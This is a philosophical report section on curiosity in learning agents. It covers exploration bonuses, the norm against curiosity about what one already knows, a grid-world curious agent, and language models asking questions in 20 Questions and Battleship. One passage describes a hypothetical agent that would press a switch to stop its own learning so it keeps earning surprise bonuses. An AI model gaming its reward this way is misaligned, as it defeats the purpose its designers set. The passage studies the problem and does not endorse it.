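The left box gives an extreme example of a value estimate that lags behind the bonus. The estimate starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each bonus, ignoring later rewards. After ten looks, the latest bonus is about one millionth, but the estimate is still 0.013, about 14,000 times larger.

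If the agent always picks the action with the higher estimate and has never opened the right box, it will keep opening the left one forever, because the estimate for the right box is still zero and the estimate for the left box shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Designers usually prevent this by making the agent try other actions occasionally. Linke and colleagues did so to have the agent repeat every action now and then and check whether its estimated reward was still accurate. Such an agent will also sometimes reopen the left box, even after its estimate for that box has become negligible.

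A bonus can be out of date if it depends on old errors. One of the bonuses in Linke and colleagues' comparison is a running average of the predictor's errors. When the average gave little weight to recent errors, the large early errors still dominated it, so the agent preferred the constant source, whose value it had already learned. Giving recent errors more weight made the agent prefer the noisy sources instead. With Autostep predictors, none of the six settings Linke and colleagues tried led the agent to concentrate on the drifting source.

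Burda and colleagues gave some of their agents separate value estimates for the bonus and the task reward, partly because the bonus changes over time and the task reward does not. When they tested this separation on its own, it brought no benefit.

### Whether each look raises a new question

Friedman, Archer and Smith discuss the ignorance norm as a norm for people, and none of these engineering papers discusses it at all. Applying it to bonuses therefore takes new arguments. In the rest of this section, any point not credited to someone by name is this report's own.

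The colour of each new card in the right box is a new question, and the agent doesn't know the answer until it looks. An agent that is curious about the current card is therefore curious about something it doesn't know, so it doesn't break the norm. The same is true of the agent in the doorway, which can't tell whether its next step will take it through.

An agent whose prediction has settled at a half still doesn't know what the next card will show. Similarly, a football fan who thinks two teams are perfectly matched, and who will never get better at forecasting their games, still doesn't know who won last night. It may seem perverse for the agent to keep looking when no further card will improve its prediction. But the norm forbids curiosity about what one already knows, and it doesn't require the answer to be useful. An agent that watches a noisy TV all day is wasting its time, but it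 isn't violating this norm.

The reply does work if the agent is supposed to be curious about how often cards drawn from the box are red. If it already knows that proportion, looking at more cards would be searching for an answer it has. The verdict therefore depends on which question the agent is supposed to be curious about. A squared-error bonus for the next card concerns that card's colour, so it fits curiosity about the colour better than curiosity about the proportion.

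However, the norm could become too easy to satisfy if each occasion counts as raising a new question. Whitcomb could say that every time he checks his alarm clock, he is asking a new question, whether it is set *now*. The same reasoning would excuse looking in the left box any number of times.

"What colour is the left card at the tenth look?" and the same question about the first look divide the possible worlds differently, since the card could be red at the first look and blue at the tenth. But if the agent knows that the card never changes, seeing red at the first look leaves only worlds in which the card is red both times, so the later question is already answered. A new occasion makes curiosity appropriate only if what the agent knows from earlier occasions leaves the new question open. The right box passes this test, while the left box and the alarm clock fail.

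An agent has a better reason to look again if it has no information that the left card is permanent. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues give this kind of reason for continued exploration in *Merits of Curiosity*. They simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards and judged the agents partly by how evenly they kept visiting every state. They argued that the world changes, so an agent that explores everything once and then stays in one corner will miss whatever appears elsewhere later. Novelty, a reward that is lower for states visited more often, generally did best on this measure.

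This justifies some repeated visits, but it doesn't turn a simple count bonus into curiosity about whether the card has changed. A change becomes more likely the longer the agent is away, so a bonus for that question should grow between visits, whereas the 1/√*n* bonus stays the same. Similarly, resetting the bonus at each episode makes sense if every episode puts a new card in the box, because the old answer no longer applies. If the card is permanent, the reset restores the bonus even though the agent already knows the answer.

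### Forgotten answers

When a predictor forgets, the agent may become ignorant again. If training on the right box has pulled the left prediction from 1 down to 0.5, the predictor no longer has the answer, and the agent doesn't break any norm by opening the left box again. The predictor that always outputs 0.75 never had the answer.

Forgetting in a machine can also resemble Beth's trouble with her keys. Many programs, including Hou and colleagues', store past observations and train the predictor on them. The observation of the red card may still be stored after the predictor has forgotten it. The program could then recover the answer by training on that observation again, without opening the box, just as Beth can recover hers without new evidence.

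If the stored observation counts as knowledge, an agent that is curious about the left card violates Friedman's version of the norm but not Smith's, which forbids curiosity only about knowledge that is before the mind. Smith's version gives the more sensible result, because the part of the program that makes predictions can't use the stored answer until it has trained on it. But unlike Beth, the agent has nothing like a feeling of knowing to indicate that its own records are worth searching.

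### Which part of the machine could break the norm

The norm applies when a subject knows the answer to a question and is curious about the question at the same time. The bonus usually arrives when the card is already in view, which is too late for it to count as curiosity. Aubret and colleagues describe a model in which all reward comes from an "internal environment", separate from the part of the agent that makes decisions. On that model, the decision-making part only receives the bonus. One can still say that a bonus ought to stop once the agent has the answer, but this is advice to the designer.

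The value estimate exists before the agent looks at the card, but it is a forecast of reward, so it is natural to judge it by its accuracy. An estimate of 0.013 is a bad forecast of a bonus of one millionth whether or not the agent knows the card's colour, so we don't need the ignorance norm to explain what is wrong with it.

That leaves the agent as a whole, which has a predictor that could store an answer and a value estimate that leads it to look. An agent with only a visit counter can't break the norm, because no part of it stores an answer about the card. An agent with the same count bonus and a good predictor at least meets half of the norm's conditions.

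A machine that can't help what it does could still break the norm, since a state of mind can break it without anyone being to blame. Daniel Friedman's version is harder to apply because it governs intentions, and all of these agents can collect their bonuses without intending to settle a question.

### Improper curiosity or none

An agent that keeps opening the left box once it has a good predictor may be curious when it ought not to be, or its behaviour may never have been curiosity about the card. The comparison with hunger helps decide which. Someone who still feels hungry after a large meal really is hungry, because food normally ends the feeling and just failed to this time. If eating had never affected the feeling, we would doubt that it was hunger.

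By this standard, a count bonus isn't curiosity about the card's colour, because the bonus for the next visit is the same whether the agent learns the colour at the first look, at the hundredth or from a screen outside. An episodic bonus isn't either, because it falls when the agent meets a familiar sight and rises again in the next episode, whatever the predictor has learned in between. These bonuses also differ from Whitcomb's checking of a working alarm clock, although they looked at first like the clearest examples of it. His curiosity presumably does end when he learns most things, which is why the fifth check is embarrassing. A count bonus never ends because the agent has learned the answer, so the extra looks aren't exceptions to how it usually works.

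Even if the designer intended the count as a stand-in for ignorance, as Nagel treats surprise as a stand-in for gaining knowledge, the bonus doesn't make the agent curious about the colour. The same bonus would stand in equally well for ignorance of the hinges, the lamp or anything else the agent might learn by opening the box. Count bonuses are still a reasonable tool for exploration, because visits and learning usually go together, and a proxy can fail in some cases without losing its function.

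An out-of-date value estimate is closer to improper curiosity. A squared-error bonus does fall as the agent learns to predict the colour, and the value estimate falls with it, but too slowly. This is much more like hunger that continues after a meal. The predictor may even compute "red" just before the agent opens the box, whereas Beth has her answer stored in memory but not in mind. In that respect the agent is more like Ben, who looks up Daniel Craig's earlier roles while he has them in mind.

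But Ben can use the answer when he decides whether to look it up. A simple agent chooses actions using its value estimates, not its prediction. Even if it predicted red perfectly, it would open the box, because that action still has the highest estimated value. It overestimates the reward for looking, just as it could overestimate the reward for pulling a lever that used to deliver points in a game.

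## Learning agents built to seek an answer and then stop

An agent with an out-of-date value estimate opens the left box because doing so used to bring a reward, not because it has anything left to find out. Some researchers have instead tried to build agents that start with something they don't know, go to where they can find it out, and then stop. Others have language models ask questions in words, and these look much more like a curious person's questions.

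### Going back or going elsewhere

*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) includes a photograph of a mug whose writing is only partly visible. A reader curious about the writing will turn to the next page, which shows the mug from another side, rather than keep staring at the photograph. By contrast, an agent that receives a bonus for being in a situation learns to return to that situation or to others like it.

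In a longer paper, *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) distinguish the situation that makes someone curious from the one that satisfies the curiosity. They argue that the two must differ, because if the first contained the answer, there would be nothing to be curious about. For the child, the closed left box is the first situation and the open box is the second. A prediction-error bonus arrives when the box is open, so the agent learns to seek the sight of the card, even though that sight ends the child's curiosity.

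Ady and colleagues also point out that reward learning relies on situations that repeat, whereas a person who finds something out doesn't normally go back to not knowing it. The closed left box looks the same before and after the agent first sees inside, so an agent that judges it by appearance alone has to give it the same value both times. If the agent's description of its situation also recorded whether it knew the colour, it could learn that opening a box brings reward only when the colour is unknown, and apply this to boxes it had never seen.

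Curiosity can lead someone back to the same place. A person who hears a floorboard creak may step on it several times to find out whether their weight causes the noise. Ady and colleagues accept this as curiosity because each step adds evidence about a pattern, as each card from the right box adds evidence about its bias. Their criticism also applies less to agents that plan, because an agent that calculates expected information gain before it looks can head for an observation it has never made.

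### What a bonus makes an agent want

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder's reward theory of desire gives another way to state the problem. On this theory, wanting something for its own sake is having a learning system that treats it as a reward. When the system represents that the thing has happened, that representation tends to produce the signal the system learns from. People therefore want whatever sets off the signal, such as a friend's company, rather than the signal itself.

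If the theory applies to an agent with a squared-error bonus, the agent wants its predictions to be wrong, because wrong predictions set off the signal, and it doesn't want to know the colour of the card, because knowing it would end the bonus. But the theory requires the agent to represent what it wants, and it is doubtful that such a simple program does. Pain and Mann's account of error signals would help meet this requirement, because it implies that the error represents how wrong the prediction was.

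Suppose only the left box is available and the agent can press a switch that stops its predictor from learning. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a predictor that moves halfway towards the card at each look, the future bonuses are worth about 0.32 in total at the start if the agent doesn't press the switch. If it does, the predictor stays at 0.5, every look brings a bonus of 0.25, and the total is worth 2.5. An agent good at collecting this bonus would therefore press the switch and never learn to predict the colour, whereas a child who wanted to know the colour would have no reason to press it.

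The best reply is that surprise leads to learning, because the predictor trains on its errors and an agent that seeks them usually ends up predicting better. Ady and colleagues add that a bonus for unfamiliar places can keep an agent at the edge of what it has explored, where a random step may take it somewhere new. Wanting surprise could be a simple creature's way of getting knowledge, much as Nagel suggests.

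This is a good explanation of why a designer, or evolution, would give an agent a desire for surprise, but the desire is still for surprise rather than learning. Similarly, a taste for sweetness leads animals to calories, but an animal with that taste will still drink sweetened water that contains none. When seeking surprise and seeking to learn would lead to different choices, as they do with the switch and the right box, the agent with the error bonus seeks surprise.

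An information-gain bonus does better, because an agent whose beliefs are frozen earns no bonus and so has no reason to press the switch. On the reward theory, the agent wants its beliefs to change in response to what it sees, which is close to Haziza's desire to come to know. But it would gain from a switch that erased its memory, because each new look at the left card would then be worth another bit. Similarly, people sometimes wish they could forget a detective novel and read it again, but that is a wish to enjoy finding out, which is different from curiosity about who did it.

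### Concepts of something unknown

To find an answer, an agent needs a way to specify what it is looking for. Ady and colleagues take theirs from the philosopher Ilhan Inan, who coined the word "inostensible". In *Curiosity and Ignorance* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2016), Inan explains that a term is inostensible for someone who doesn't know what it refers to. For example, Sherlock Holmes can form the description "the murderer of Smith" from concepts he already has, and realise that he doesn't know whom it refers to. An inostensible concept is thus a concept of something one knows one doesn't know.

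According to Inan, behind every instance of curiosity about who, where or why is an "inostensible" description, one whose referent the curious person doesn't know. For a whether-question, such as whether there is liquid water on Mars, it is a whole sentence instead. Curiosity also requires interest, since a newspaper reader may notice that they don't know who "the head of UEFA" is and turn the page. Curiosity that is strong enough causes a desire to know. This account differs from both the questioning view and the desire-to-know view because the content of curiosity can be a description of a thing, and the desire is an effect of the curiosity.

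For the child, "the colour of the card in the left box" is inostensible until she looks, meaning that she doesn't know which colour it refers to. The description picks out red in some possible worlds and blue in others, just as a target variable does, so it gives the same partition as her question. It differs from a target variable in that the child has it in mind and uses it.

Ady and colleagues explain why such a concept is useful with a detective story in which a dark fluid has splashed a wall. A reader can think about *how the dark fluid ended up on the wall* without knowing the answer. The reader knows from the concept what any answer must explain, so they can plan how to get it, by reading on or by asking someone who has finished the book. They can also recognise the answer when it comes, in this case a waiter's remark that two clergymen threw soup.

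Inan allows that this may not take much sophistication. He imagines a caveman without language who has lost his axe and combines his representation of the axe with one of places, to form something like *the location of Axe*. This bothers the caveman enough to make him search. He has no concept of knowledge, and Inan thinks it would be wrong to say that he wants to know anything, since he only wants to find his axe. Some might call his state "proto-curiosity", and animals and infants may have it too.

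### Five properties of human curiosity

Ady and colleagues use research on people and animals to identify five properties that they think curious machines should have. They mean *specific* curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information rather than a general wish for stimulation.

- **Directedness.** A curious learner acts to reach the unknown thing. In one study, researchers put a trivia question beside a lift and said that the answer was in the stairwell, and more people took the stairs.
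- **Cessation when satisfied.** The motivation ends as soon as the learner has the answer.
- **Voluntary exposure.** Learners seek out situations that will make them curious, as people do when they buy puzzles and mystery novels.
- **Transience.** Curiosity ends when something else takes the learner's attention. People who had failed to solve a puzzle made less effort to get the solution if the offer came 24 hours later.
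- **Coherent long-term learning.** Curiosity favours unknowns that connect with what the learner already knows.

Ady and colleagues found very little experimental work on whether curiosity ends when people get the answer. The main exception is a study in which people saw a blurred picture, and those who then saw the clear version reported less curiosity than those who didn't. In four other experiments, most participants chose not to have someone tease them with missing information and then supply it, which is evidence against voluntary exposure, the idea that people seek out situations that make them curious. Ady and colleagues suggest that people learn to seek out such situations only for familiar kinds of puzzle. The claim that curiosity is transient also conflicts with Friedman's view that a person can be curious about a question for a lifetime, unless "curiosity" covers both a passing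 condition and a standing interest.

Cessation when satisfied resembles the ignorance norm, but it describes how curiosity behaves rather than how it ought to behave. Whitcomb's alarm clock example suggests that people sometimes don't fit this description.

### An agent that goes to its target

Ady and colleagues built a small agent with the first three properties. They modelled it on a reader who finishes a novel and goes back to the bookshop for a different one, instead of rereading the last page. The agent moves on an 11 by 11 grid, where it can stay put or go up, sideways or diagonally up. Moving off the top takes it back to the middle of the bottom row. The centre square represents the bookshop, and the environment gives no reward.

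The agent keeps two sets of values for the squares. The lasting values build up over its whole life, and the temporary ones exist only while it is curious. One cycle goes as follows:

1. When the agent isn't curious, it usually moves to the neighbouring square with the highest lasting value, and sometimes moves at random.
2. When it reaches the centre, the program switches it into a curious state and picks a target at random from nine squares near the top.
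3. The program calculates temporary values by charging a penalty of 1 for every move until the target. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target has a value of 0, a square one move away has −1, and squares two, three and four moves away have −1.9, −2.71 and about −3.44.
4. The agent always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest temporary value, which takes it straight to the target.
5. When it arrives, the program deletes the target and sets all the temporary values to zero.

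The lasting values change after every move, including those the agent makes while curious:

change in *V*(*x*) = 0.01 × [*R* + 0.9 × *V*(*x*′) − *V*(*x*) − *V*_curious(*x*)]

Here *x* is the square the agent is leaving, *x*′ is the next one, *V* is the lasting value, *V*_curious is the temporary value and *R* is the reward, which is always zero. Temporary values are never positive, so subtracting one can only raise the lasting value. The centre is four moves from every target, so the first trip raises its lasting value by about 0.034.

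In 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the centre had the highest lasting value on average by the end, while the possible targets stayed close to zero. The agent learned to return to the centre rather than to targets it had already visited.

The last term of the formula has the same effect on the lasting values as a bonus for being curious, and this bonus is largest when the agent is furthest from its target. It doesn't lead the agent to linger, because a curious agent follows only the temporary values. But on the reward theory, the bonus still means that this agent wants to be curious. Ady and colleagues say the term came from intuition more than theory.

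### Removing one property at a time

Ady and colleagues then removed parts of the program one by one and repeated the 30 runs.

| Part removed | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Direct travel to the target (directedness) | Circled along arbitrary paths and reached 1.2 targets per run on average, and none at all in nearly half the runs |
| Deleting the target on arrival (cessation) | Went straight to its first target and stayed there for the rest of the run |
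| The effect of curiosity on lasting values (voluntary exposure) | Went directly to each target but returned to the centre only by chance, and reached 54.2 targets per run, far fewer than the full agent |
| The penalty for each move | Wandered at random throughout |

They also replaced the penalty with a positive reward for reaching the target. The agent behaved almost exactly as before, and when both versions used the same random numbers, their first 1,071 steps were identical. Some psychologists think curiosity is unpleasant and that people seek answers partly for relief. In this agent, using a penalty or a reward to motivate the search made little difference to its behavior.

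The results for directedness and cessation follow almost directly from the code. Without the instruction to delete the target, the agent will stay there. The preference for the centre is more informative, because the agent had to learn it. The experiments show that the three parts work together in this program, but they can't show that curiosity in general needs all three.

Larger grids revealed a flaw in how the agent stops. Every square the agent crosses while curious gains some value that remains after the temporary values have gone. On a grid 101 squares wide, without the return to the middle of the bottom row, the agent could end its search for the target on time and still get stuck among squares it had crossed on an earlier trip. In one such run it visited the centre only twice in 5,000 steps.

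### What the designers supplied

Ady and colleagues specified in advance which square makes the agent curious and which squares can satisfy it, so the program doesn't work out what the agent is ignorant of. They also gave the agent a perfect map, so it could calculate the way to any target. They present the agent as a first demonstration and acknowledge that recognising an unknown and predicting what would resolve it are unsolved problems. Ady (2023), in *Specific Machine Curiosity*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, likewise implements three of the five properties.

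There is also nothing to learn at the target. The agent has no predictor and no beliefs about what it will find, so its curious state ends when it arrives, not when it has an answer. An agent built like this for the two boxes would walk to the left box, open it and stop, even if the inside were too dark to see the card. If a screen outside showed the card's colour, the agent would still walk to the box. The agent is a little like the caveman, who wants to reach his axe rather than know where it is, but the caveman, unlike the agent, has his own representation of what he is looking for.

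The agent does go elsewhere and then stop, a behavior that the bonuses in earlier sections don't reliably produce. But it lacks a concept of something unknown that it could use to identify which observations count as an answer.

### Questions in words

Language models can put such a concept into words. A model that asks "Is it a mammal?" in a guessing game is narrowing down *the animal the other player has in mind*, though it may not choose its questions well. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents built on language models explore mostly by varying their outputs. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for the improvement it expects, and retains what it has learned.

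*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this by choosing questions for their expected information gain. The method was tested on the game 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify something by asking at most 20 yes-or-no questions. At each turn, the program has the language model list possible answers and discards any that conflict with the replies so far. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how likely a "yes" would be for each item on the list. The program calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the one with the highest.

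If the player knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century, "Was this person born in the 19th century?" has an expected information gain of about zero, because the answer is already certain. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" also has almost no expected gain, because the answer would remain nearly as uncertain even if the player knew who the person was. "Is this person European?" has an expected gain of 0.80 bits in an illustrative calculation by Choudhury and colleagues, because it splits the candidates fairly evenly and has a clear answer for each one.

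With 100 animals to identify, the model GPT-4o had a success rate of 45% when it asked questions freely and 93% with BED-LLM. The rate rose from 45% to 86% for celebrities and from 34% to 64% for miscellaneous things. When the program let GPT-4o judge which question was most informative, from the same kind of candidates, it identified 70% of the animals. Success fell to 25% when the program stopped discarding items that conflicted with earlier replies. GPT-4o could ask sensible questions but was poor at keeping track of the answers.

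Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, used a version of Battleship in which a player called the Captain chooses each turn whether to shoot or ask a question. The Captain has 40 shots to sink the ships hidden on a board of 64 squares, and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who can see the board. Forty-two people played the game in pairs, and language models played on the same boards.

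Some models often asked questions whose answers already followed from what they had been told. Llama-4-Scout, a small model, did this in 18.5% of its questions, and GPT-4o in 14.6%. People and GPT-5 rarely did. When a program chose the candidate question with the highest expected gain, the rate fell to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o.

A needless question of this kind resembles curiosity about something one already knows. But the model may not have drawn the conclusion that its information supports. In that case, the question would violate only the strictest version of the ignorance norm, which would also forbid a mathematician to wonder about an unproved theorem. A rule that picks the question with the highest expected gain avoids needless questions whenever a better one is available, even though it contains no norm about knowledge.

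### Whether they stop

In Battleship, the weaker models used 14 or 15 of their 15 questions, mostly at the start, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight. Grand and colleagues gave the weaker models a rule for deciding between a question and a shot:

ask if 0.95 × (chance of a hit after the answer) > (chance of a hit now)

The rule, combined with better choices of questions and shots, enabled Llama-4-Scout to beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons, at about 1% of the cost. Better questions alone had hardly improved its play. Under this rule, no question is worth asking once the best shot has a 95% chance of hitting, so the Captain stops asking even if it has no idea where the other ships are. It may start again after taking that shot.

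BED-LLM, by contrast, ends the game with a guess. When only one item is left on its list, say a penguin, the program asks "Is it a penguin?" It stops if the reply is "yes" and carries on if it is "no". By the program's own measure, this question has an expected gain of exactly zero because only one candidate remains, so Choudhury and colleagues had to add the guess as a separate instruction. The guess is still a sensible check, because the model may have left the right animal off the list.

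Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* when they used expected information gain as a training reward. They treat asking informative questions and recognising when one has enough information as separate skills. The information reward doesn't measure whether the search has succeeded. With eight equally likely animals left, a question that splits them in half gains 1 bit, but guessing one of them gains only 0.54 bits. The researchers therefore added a small penalty for every question and a large reward for a correct guess, which gave the model a reason to finish. The trained model's success rate was more than double that of the original.

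A curious person should stop when the question has an answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, define that point much as Groenendijk and Stokhof did, as when all the remaining possibilities give the same answer. In tests with more than 5,000 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, models including GPT-5 often stopped too early. On logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They could solve the logic problems when given the missing facts, so their failure was in asking for them.

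Other agents stop too late. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents with search tools rarely act on their own judgments of the evidence, and may query a source again after judging its results useless. Giving them more information about the rules and costs changed when they stopped, but not what they based the decision on. Training can help, and *CaRT* (2025) trains models to decide at each step whether to continue or answer. But *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) found a tradeoff across every version of a trained model, with those most willing to ask while a task was unfinished being worse at stopping once it was done.

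The models in most of these studies are older or smaller than the best ones now available, and GPT-5 was already much better than GPT-4o at Battleship, so the failures are not permanent limits. But they show that an agent can ask good questions even if its search doesn't depend on whether it has the answer.

### Whether asking shows wanting

The Captain asks where the ships are in order to sink them, just as the customer who needs a refill asks whether the pharmacy is open. The Captain's decision rule is based only on the chance of a hit, so such an agent may have a question without being curious about it.

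BED-LLM is a better candidate because it chooses questions purely for what they would reveal about the target. It also does well on the earlier test of whether someone can change the agent's question without rewriting its reward formula. Changing "animal" to "celebrity" in the instructions redirects the whole search, while the calculation of expected gain stays the same. This is stronger evidence that the agent represents a question than anything in the agents with prediction-error bonuses.

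It is weaker evidence of a desire. On the reward theory, BED-LLM doesn't want the answer, because it receives no reward signal and nothing in it learns from success. Hartmann's model did learn from rewards, but only in training. On a theory that identifies desires with dispositions to act, there is a stronger case that BED-LLM wants the answer, since the whole program reliably does what would get it the answer. Even then, the desire would belong to the program and the language model together, because the model alone is worse at choosing between the questions it proposes.

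In ordinary conversation, asking a question is even less closely tied to wanting the answer. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) uses "model curiosity" for questions that bring out gaps in knowledge, assumptions or alternatives. In four collections of conversations, these made up 17–28% of the models' questions, and users tended to give more exploratory replies to them. This definition classifies questions by what they contribute to the conversation, and a teacher's questions can contribute the same things even when the teacher already knows every answer.

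For open-ended curiosity, Amayuelas and colleagues also require that the agent choose for itself what to investigate. The agents in these games don't, because the rules set the topic. But a question that someone else chose can still arouse curiosity, as a teacher's puzzle does. An agent that took its question from someone else, noticed when a chance remark settled it, and stopped asking would have a stronger claim to want the answer than one that invented its own questions and then ignored the replies.
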